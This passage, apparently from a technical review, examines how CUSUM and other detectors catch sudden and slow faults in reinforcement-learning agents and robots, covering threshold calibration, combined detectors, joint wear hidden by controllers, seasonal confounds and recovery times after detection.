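The results from OOD-RL-Bench fit this explanation. When Mittag and colleagues labelled the later part of normal flights as perturbed, CUSUM's AUROC averaged 0.637 with a standard deviation of 0.257 between flights, so its total changed quite differently from one flight to another even without a fault. Its average delay over the nine faults was 145.5 steps, much shorter than PEDM's 271.9, but its AUROC was close to that of guessing, so many of its alarms were probably false.

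Changing clean scores can also cause a detector to miss faults. On Reacher, a simulated arm that moves its tip to a target, PEDM separated severe action scaling from normal steps with an AUROC of 0.95. With CUSUM, detection still took 196.6 steps on average, so it raised almost no alarms, possibly because the arm moves a lot at the start of an episode and then holds still. Prediction errors would be large at first and raise the CUSUM total in every clean run, so the threshold would have to be above that level. A fault that begins later, when normal errors are small, may never raise the total as far.

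Before accumulating scores, a tester should therefore remove their normal pattern. One way is to subtract the average clean score at the same step and divide by the usual spread at that step. If episodes run at different speeds, comparing scores at the same phase, such as the same height above the landing pad, works better. Bourazas describes the standard remedy for correlation, which is to predict each normal score from earlier ones and accumulate only the prediction errors. This makes a textbook threshold roughly valid again. If half of each deviation carries over to the next score, the same fault then stands out only 58% as much from the noise, because correlated scores contain less evidence than independent ones.

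### Setting the threshold

The safest way to set a CUSUM threshold is to run the rule on whole clean episodes, record the highest total in each, and choose a threshold that only an acceptable share of episodes exceed. Nasvytis and colleagues do this with a target of 1%. This method accounts for patterns and correlations in the scores, and it gives the false alarm rate per episode, which is probably what an operator cares about.

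The procedure uses no slack, which helps it detect slow faults but lets any mismatch between test and reference conditions accumulate. The published algorithm also resets the total at zero during the test but not during calibration, so test totals are higher than those used to set the threshold. For independent noise with a constant average, this would roughly double the false alarm rate, from 1% to 2% of episodes. Anyone reusing the method should use the same reset rule for calibration and testing.

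A 1% target also requires many clean runs. With 20 episodes, the 99th percentile is roughly the highest total. Even if none of 20 separate test episodes has a false alarm, the true rate could be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 episodes without a false alarm.

If the threshold is the highest single score from clean runs, as Mittag and colleagues set it for PEDM, collecting more clean data makes the detector slower, because the highest score tends to rise as more scores are collected. Among 1,000 normally distributed scores, the highest is about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and among 10,000 it is about 3.9. With 334 steps after onset, this increase raises the average recorded delay for the example step change from about 78 to 237 steps, although the detector's scores are the same.

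With the higher threshold, the detector raises an alarm in about 52% of runs with the step change and 34% of runs with the ramp. The average delays, about 237 and 296 steps, are fairly similar only because both include many runs without an alarm. PEDM's delays of 297 and 326 steps on the lander have the same problem.

A detector that accumulates evidence can have a very low false alarm rate without such long delays. For CUSUM with a slack of 0.5, raising the threshold from 5 to about 9.3 reduces false alarms from one in 930 steps to one in 70,000. About 1% of 700-step runs would then have a false alarm, provided the scores behave as assumed. By the simple formulas, the higher threshold increases the delay from 10 to 19 steps on the step change and from 145 to 161 on the ramp.

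The effect of a stricter threshold on sensitivity to slow drift also depends on the agent. Doubling the threshold of Hong's main detector raised the slowest detectable drift rate by about 35% on HalfCheetah but by about 155% on Ant, according to the curves Hong fitted. Hong attributes the difference to Ant's occasional very large errors in normal running. Doubling the number of consecutive steps that the error must stay above the threshold raised the rate by only 17% on HalfCheetah and 38% on Ant. On a robot like Ant, requiring a longer run of high errors may therefore prevent false alarms with less loss of sensitivity to slow drift than raising the threshold.

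### Testing on other drift rates

The best settings depend on the drift rate, so a tester who tunes and tests on the same ramp will get an optimistic result. In Knoth's table, a tester who tuned on a drift rate of 0.1 would choose a slack of 0.75. At a rate of 0.005, that setting takes 112 steps to detect the drift, 29% longer than a slack of 0.25. A tester who tuned at 0.005 would choose the slack of 0.25, which at a rate of 0.1 takes only 8% longer than a slack of 0.75. If there is time to tune on only one rate, a slow one is safer.

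For the moon lander, a tester could tune on ramps of 100 and 300 steps and save ramps of 50, 200 and 600 steps, plus a sudden change, for the final test. The 600-step ramp needs longer episodes or a lower final strength. The final test should also use new random seeds and new clean runs. If the tester changes the settings after seeing the final results, the ramps from that test become tuning data and the tester needs new ones.

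Holding back one type of fault from tuning is also useful. A longer prediction horizon chosen using data from a drifting sensor may not help detect a slow loss of engine power, because the one-step error from a change in physics already grows with the fault.

### Running a fast and a slow detector together

No single setting is best for both sudden and gradual faults, but a tester can run two detectors and act on whichever raises an alarm first. Bourazas notes that industrial users often combine CUSUM with a simple threshold on single readings, which catches large sudden changes immediately.

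The two detectors have to share the false alarm allowance. If they raise false alarms every $A_1$ and $A_2$ steps on average, the pair raises one about every $A$ steps, where

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}.$$

Bourazas gives this formula for a pair of CUSUM rules, one that detects rises and one that detects falls. For other pairs it is a conservative estimate, because it counts coinciding false alarms twice. The table divides an allowance of one false alarm per 1,000 steps between a threshold on single scores and a CUSUM rule with a slack of 0.25, using the simple delay formulas for CUSUM.

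| Share for single scores | Single-score threshold | CUSUM threshold | CUSUM delay, step change | CUSUM delay, ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8.6 | 11.4 | 109 |
| One tenth | 3.72 | 8.8 | 11.7 | 109 |
| Half | 3.29 | 9.9 | 13.2 | 113 |

Giving the fast detector a tenth of the allowance barely weakens the slow one. If a sudden fault raises the score by 5 standard deviations, the score would still exceed the single-score threshold of 3.72 on the first step 90% of the time, while CUSUM alone would usually need two steps. For faults that large, the extra detector saves only about one step.

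The benefit can be much larger if the two detectors use different scores. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining DEXTER with PEDM but didn't test the combination. On scaled actions in the cart and pole, acting on the first alarm from either would have given an average delay of at most 44.8 steps for the small fault and 1.7 for the severe one, assuming DEXTER's alarms on the small fault weren't false alarms. Both thresholds would have to be somewhat higher to keep the original false alarm rate, which would lengthen these delays. The tester can set the two thresholds on clean episodes by counting the episodes in which either detector raises an alarm.

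## Slow wear and changing conditions in deployed agents

The ramps in the tests so far finish within one run, but machines wear out over months. Suppose friction in a robot's joint rises by half over a million time steps. In an episode of 1,000 steps, it rises by 0.05% of its starting value. The multiplier that Mittag and colleagues apply to the moon lander grows 12,000 times as fast. A detector for slow wear therefore has to compare episodes with each other, because almost nothing changes within each one.

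### Keeping the reference across episodes

Suppose the full 50% rise in friction would raise the anomaly score by five standard deviations, with independent noise at each step. A detector that uses the first half of each episode as the reference for the second half must detect a difference of 0.0025 standard deviations. Noise alone gives that difference a standard deviation of 0.063, 25 times as large. The comparison is no easier in the last episode, when friction is 50% higher, because both halves then include the extra friction. Even averaged over all 1,000 comparisons, the difference would be only slightly larger than the noise in the average.

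If the reference data is fixed and dates from when the robot was new, the whole rise in friction since then counts toward detection. At one false alarm per ten million steps, the theoretical limit for detecting a ramp is then about 15,700 steps, or 16 episodes, by which time friction has risen by 0.8%.

Carrying evidence over from one episode to the next matters less in this idealized case. A detector with fixed reference data that reset its total to zero every episode would find enough evidence within a single episode by about the 36th. But real episodes differ in load, temperature and task, so high scores in one episode may only mean that the episode was unusual. If the average score varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 0.3, the detector has to combine many episodes. With one false alarm per 1,000 episodes, the limit is then about 53 episodes, by which time friction has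 risen by 2.7%. A simple way to combine episodes is to save the average score of each one and run CUSUM on those averages without resetting it.

Lee and Shim (2025), in *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures*, also compare recent episodes with a fixed baseline. They represent each episode as a sequence of states and measure, for example, how many insertions, deletions and substitutions would turn one sequence into another. But if the states are coarse, a slight rise in friction may not change the sequence for a long time.

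To test a detector on slow wear, a tester can hold the wear constant within each episode and raise it a little between episodes. The detector would have to keep its memory throughout the series. A million steps is practical in a simple simulator, since training the lander's policy alone took 210,000 steps. Simulation studies of worn robots already hold wear constant within episodes. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* keeps each joint's strength fixed within an episode in most of its tests. *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (2026), which stress-tests policies for robot arms, lists worn gears and bearings as fixed conditions and models only temperature effects as gradual.

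### How fast real machines wear

*Uncertainty Aware Functional Behavior Prediction and Material Fatigue Assessment for Circular Factory* (2026) uses measurements from an angle grinder's gear stage that ran on a test bench for 400 hours, repeating the same 100-second load cycle about 14,400 times. Engineers inspected the gears after 50, 100, 200 and 300 hours and tracked wear by the increasing play between the parts. If each cycle were an episode, it would contain on average about 1/14,400 of the total wear.

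Industrial robots wear more slowly. According to *On Modeling and Diagnosis of Friction and Wear in Industrial Robots*, engineers design them to run for several years without interruption, and maintenance crews service them with little regard to their actual condition. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024) note in *Incipient fault diagnosis for robot manipulators based on evolution of friction characteristics* that wear experiments can require running a robot under high load for months or years until it fails.

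The best recent field data come from *Geometric Attractor Monitoring* (Bonsergent-Brachet, Read and Abboud, 2026), which covers 21 robots from a car manufacturer's fleet of about 5,000, with up to three years of data for each. Sixteen had no documented mechanical problems, and five failed on known dates. The data give the difference between commanded and measured torque at each of a robot's six joints, sampled five times a second.

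The detector treats every three consecutive readings from the joint as a point in space and divides the space into a grid. It marks every cell that contains a point from a healthy reference period, and these marks stay fixed afterwards. Each later point scores 1 if it falls in an unmarked cell and 0 otherwise. The health indicator is the average of the last 5,000 scores, which covers about 17 minutes of readings.

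The indicator tended to rise on the robots that failed, though unevenly. Its rank correlation with time averaged 0.61, where 1 means it never fell. Neural networks that predicted or reconstructed the readings scored between 0.42 and 0.52. On a simulated machine whose wear grew steadily, the grid scored 0.998, while two networks that predicted the next reading scored only 0.59 and 0.79. Bonsergent-Brachet and colleagues attribute the networks' lower scores to their tendency to average over a machine's different modes of operation. The small change from one reading to the next may also have contributed, as it does with a drifting sensor.

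The study reports trends but no alarm times, so it is unclear how early an alarm would have come. Choosing an alarm threshold would also be difficult because the indicator's value at failure varied between robots, with a standard deviation of about 60% of the average rise. A threshold that suited one robot could trigger far too late for another. The 60% figure is itself uncertain because it comes from only five failures.

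### How a controller hides wear

A controller that corrects its own errors can keep a worn machine moving normally for a long time. Suppose a joint needs 6 units of torque for its usual movement, and the controller can command at most 10. As the motor weakens, the controller commands more torque to compensate, up to that limit.

| Remaining motor strength | Commanded torque | Delivered torque |
|---|---|---|
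| 100% | 6.0 | 6 |
| 80% | 7.5 | 6 |
| 60% | 10.0 | 6 |
| 50% | 10.0 | 5 |

A detector that monitors only the joint's position cannot detect the wear until the motor has lost 40% of its strength, because the movement does not get worse before then. A detector that monitors the command could respond much earlier, because the command has already risen by a quarter when the motor has lost 20% of its strength.

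Dong, Guo and Berger (2026), in *Prescribed-Performance Tracking Under Limited and Degraded Actuation*, analyse this loss of margin mathematically and in simulations of a spacecraft. They also calculate how long a machine is certain to stay within its permitted error if the actuator then fails completely. If the permitted error is constant, that time is any $T$ for which

$$VT + \tfrac{1}{2}MT^2 < m.$$

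Here $m$ is the distance left before the error exceeds its limit, $V$ is the error's rate of change when the actuator fails, and $M$ is the error's largest acceleration. With half a metre left, a speed of 0.1 metres per second and an acceleration of 0.2 metres per second squared, the error takes at least about 1.8 seconds to exceed its limit. The wear may have taken months, but a detector that waits for the movement to go wrong could have only seconds to raise its alarm. Under a much faster drift, the simulated robot Hopper fell before any alarm.

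Other parts of the machine can also compensate for a fault. In *Adaptive Model Predictive Control of Nonlinear Generic Urban Air Mobility* (2026), one motor of a simulated aircraft loses half its control authority. Five other propellers speed up, and the aircraft still follows its commanded velocity satisfactorily. The fault would be hard to detect from the velocity but is clear from the propeller speeds.

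Some controllers estimate a fault and cancel it. *Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation* (2026) describes a drone controller that subtracts the estimated sensor fault from the measurement and corrects the command for the estimated actuator fault. Once the estimates are accurate, the faults no longer affect the drone's behaviour, except for a small error if the faults are still changing. A monitor should therefore record the estimates, since they grow with the fault even while the flight looks normal.

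A learned policy can work the same way. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning* trains a network to estimate each joint's remaining strength from the last ten observations and actions, and the policy uses these estimates to shift effort to stronger joints. In simulation, this raised the average return on badly degraded versions of Cassie, a two-legged robot, from 3.94 to 40.50. The network can detect slow wear from only ten steps because it learned in training how joints behave at each level of strength, so it doesn't need a record of the decline. But the main tests included no strength loss smaller than 30%, so they don't show whether the estimates could reveal a loss of 5%.

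### Temperature, load and season

Comparing an agent's behavior with a fixed reference reveals slow wear, but it also reveals slow changes that are harmless. *Modeling and Experiment Design for Identification of Wear in a Robot Joint* (Bittencourt and Axelsson, 2014) reports accelerated wear tests in which temperature and load changed friction more than wear did. A detector that scored friction alone would therefore mostly measure temperature and load.

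Seasons cause the same problem over a longer period. Suppose friction varies with the factory's temperature, rising and falling by 10% over the year, while wear adds 5% a year. At its steepest, the seasonal change is about 13 times as fast as the wear. A detector whose reference data comes from summer could raise an alarm every winter on a healthy robot. Comparing each week with the same week a year earlier removes the seasonal effect and leaves the 5% from wear, but the first comparison is possible only after a year.

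If the machine measures temperature and load, the tester can instead use healthy data to estimate how friction depends on them, then score only the difference from the expected friction. This is better than widening the reference data to include every condition, because a detector that ignores temperature would accept a joint that is too stiff for a warm day but might be normal for a cold one. The healthy data still have to cover the range of conditions. The healthy period shown for one of the car factory's robots covers only three months, so it can't include a full year of temperatures.

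Correcting for temperature can also remove some evidence of wear. A worn joint may run hotter from extra friction, and the correction would then treat part of the wear as a harmless effect of heat. Correcting for air temperature instead, or checking the joint before it warms up, would reduce this problem.

False alarms are expensive in a large fleet. With 5,000 robots and six joints each, one false alarm per joint per year means about 82 needless inspections a day. Bonsergent-Brachet and colleagues argue that CUSUM raises false alarms whenever a robot switches between kinds of movement, and that isolation forests flag rare but normal tasks as faults. They tested the isolation forest, which came third of eleven methods on the factory data, but did not test CUSUM. Their own detector doesn't fully solve the problem, because reprogramming a robot for a new task makes the reference data obsolete.

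### Agents that keep learning

An agent that continues to learn after deployment changes its own behaviour, so it visits different states and earns different rewards even if its environment stays the same. Lee and Shim point out that visits to new states suggest a change in the environment if the policy is unchanged, but this inference doesn't hold while the policy is still changing. They also note that other agents' learning can look like drift to a single agent.

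Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested detectors on two agents that were still learning. The speaker knows the colour of a target landmark and sends a message, which the listener uses to move to the target. The agents trained for a million steps in episodes of 25 steps, and the task changed halfway through, at episode 20,000. Either the landmarks got new colours or the reward moved to a different landmark. There were three runs for each type of change.

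The detectors monitor only the total reward of each episode. The main one, PPR (Patterns of Past Rewards), averages this reward over the last eight episodes and measures how much the average changes from one episode to the next. A statistical test compares the ten most recent changes with slightly earlier ones. Of the two simpler detectors, one applies the same test to the averaged rewards and the other applies it to the raw rewards.

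| Detector | Average delay in episodes, new reward | Average delay in episodes, new colours | Alarms before the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPR | 251 | 262 | 10.7 and 8.3 |
| Averaged rewards | 104 | 52 | 298 and 300 |
| Raw rewards | 18,424 (one run of three) | 4,178 (one run of three) | 0 and 0.3 |

The detector that uses averaged rewards may not have responded to the changes at all, although it seemed to be the fastest. It raised about 300 alarms in 20,000 episodes, or one every 67 episodes. If false alarms continued at that rate, the first one after the change would take about that long on average, which is close to the measured delays. The detector also raised no more alarms after the change than before it.

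PPR's results are more convincing. It raised a false alarm about once every 1,900 to 2,400 episodes, so a delay of around 250 in both experiments is unlikely to be due to chance. But the result depends heavily on the settings. With an average over five episodes instead of eight, the delay for the new colours was 674 episodes, and false alarms came about every 940. With ten episodes, the delay was 1,100. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva compared these settings on the same three runs they used for the main result, so the delay of 262 is probably optimistic. They also trained agents without any change to the task but don't report how often PPR raised an alarm on those runs.

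All these changes were sudden, and PPR is poorly suited to slow ones. It squares the change in the eight-episode average reward from one episode to the next. If the reward falls by 1 all at once, this average falls by 0.125 per episode until it reaches the new level. If the same fall takes 1,000 episodes, the average changes by only 0.001 per episode, and the squared value is about 16,000 times smaller. The test also uses only the last 25 values, so a slow decline becomes part of its reference data.

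To detect slow wear, a tester could run a frozen copy of the policy at regular intervals, because changes in its results can't come from learning. The tester could also monitor how the machine responds to each action, since the laws of motion don't depend on the policy. However, a learned model of those responses can still give large errors when the updated policy visits states that the model has rarely seen. Continued learning can also hide wear, because the agent gradually learns to work around a weak joint.

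### Checks, limits and human review

Slow wear leaves time for responses that would be useless after a sudden failure, such as a scheduled check in which the robot always makes the same movement. Zhou and colleagues move one joint back and forth at constant speed, so acceleration does not affect the torque. Friction reverses with the direction of movement but gravity does not, so half the difference between the forward and backward torques gives the friction. The check needs only the motor's current and position, which the robot already records.

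They measured friction from a cold start until the joint had warmed up, because operators don't want to wait for a stable temperature before a check. They used load as a substitute for wear to set the limit for degradation. A joint counts as degraded when its friction without a load exceeds that of a healthy joint carrying a chosen load. This avoids months of wear tests but assumes that wear affects friction in much the same way as load does.

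A fixed movement also removes the effects of the task and of the agent's learning. In the example where friction rises by half over a million steps, a check every 20,000 steps would find a further 1% rise each time. If repeated checks on a healthy joint vary with a standard deviation of 2%, a threshold of three standard deviations is 6%, which the wear would reach at about the sixth check, after 120,000 steps. A check of 200 steps would take only 1% of the robot's working time.

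When a check shows some wear, the robot can usually continue with less demanding work. *RUL-Aware RRT\** (2026) describes a planner for robot arms that uses each joint's remaining useful life to move weakening joints less. Under each of three simulated wear curves, the arm completed more tasks before its first joint failed. *Human-on-the-loop Resilient Control of InverterBased Resources Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) reviews an older approach that reduces the commands to a degraded actuator to keep them within its limits. Both responses change the robot's behaviour, so a detector that doesn't allow for them may count them as further drift.

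Human review can begin at a set level of wear, well before the margin runs out. The joint in the earlier example reaches its torque limit when the motor is down to 60% of its strength, so 80% is a reasonable level for review. If the motor loses 1% of its original strength per week, the review comes after 20 weeks and leaves another 20 to arrange a repair. Accelerating wear leaves less time. If the loss grows with the 1.5th power of time and also reaches 20% after 20 weeks, it reaches 40% only 12 weeks later. Reviewers should therefore consider how fast the motor has been wearing recently as well as how worn it is.

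### When the response takes longer than detection

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) measured how long a system took to detect a change and to recover from it. The system monitors an image classifier and requests the correct labels for a small random sample of recent images. From these, it calculates an upper bound on the classifier's error rate. If the bound is below 20%, the system can continue as normal or make small corrections. If the bound is higher, it passes images to a fallback such as human review and schedules either retraining or a return to an earlier version of the classifier.

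One experiment compared a sudden change with a fast and a slow ramp on a stream of small photographs. Recovery time is the time from the onset of the change until the error rate returns to 20% or below.

| Change | Steps to detection | Steps to recovery | Steps from detection to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 15 | 58 | 43 |
| Fast ramp | 16 | 63 | 47 |
| Slow ramp | 19 | 72 | 53 |

The slow ramp added 4 steps to detection and 14 to recovery, so most of the extra time came after the alarm. Lamaakal and colleagues say the delay occurs because the error rate approaches the limit gradually, so the system requests labels and makes corrections later.

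Other results in the paper are stronger evidence that detection is not always the bottleneck. On the same photographs, a system that only raised alarms detected changes after 16 steps but took 185 to recover, while the full system detected them after 15 and took 58 to recover. On tissue images from several hospitals, recovery took 54 steps when labels arrived immediately and 78 when they arrived 100 steps late, while detection took 20 or 21. A faster detector would have helped little in these cases.

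The ramp results are weaker evidence than they look because the paper defines onset as the midpoint of an S-shaped ramp, when the change is already at half strength. The paper doesn't report how steep the ramps were. If the slow one took 220 steps to go from 10% to 90% of full strength, it reached 10% about 110 steps before the stated onset. Counted from there, detection would take 129 of the 182 steps to recovery, making it the longer part after all. The 53 steps between detection and recovery don't depend on where the count starts, so the finding that the response took longer on the slow ramp still holds.

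Image classifiers are also a limited guide to agents, because an agent's mistakes can carry it into worse states while it waits for help. A classifier can easily hand over a single image, which a walking robot can't do with a single step. The two also receive different evidence. A person can label an old image correctly, but a robot is rarely told later which action would have been right, though it does find out immediately how its body moved.

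The results apply best to the organization that operates the agent, which has to confirm a problem, choose a response and carry it out. Those steps can take far longer for a worn joint than for a classifier, because reverting to earlier software won't repair worn gears. If a spare part takes three weeks to arrive, detecting the wear a day sooner makes little difference unless the joint is already close to its limit.
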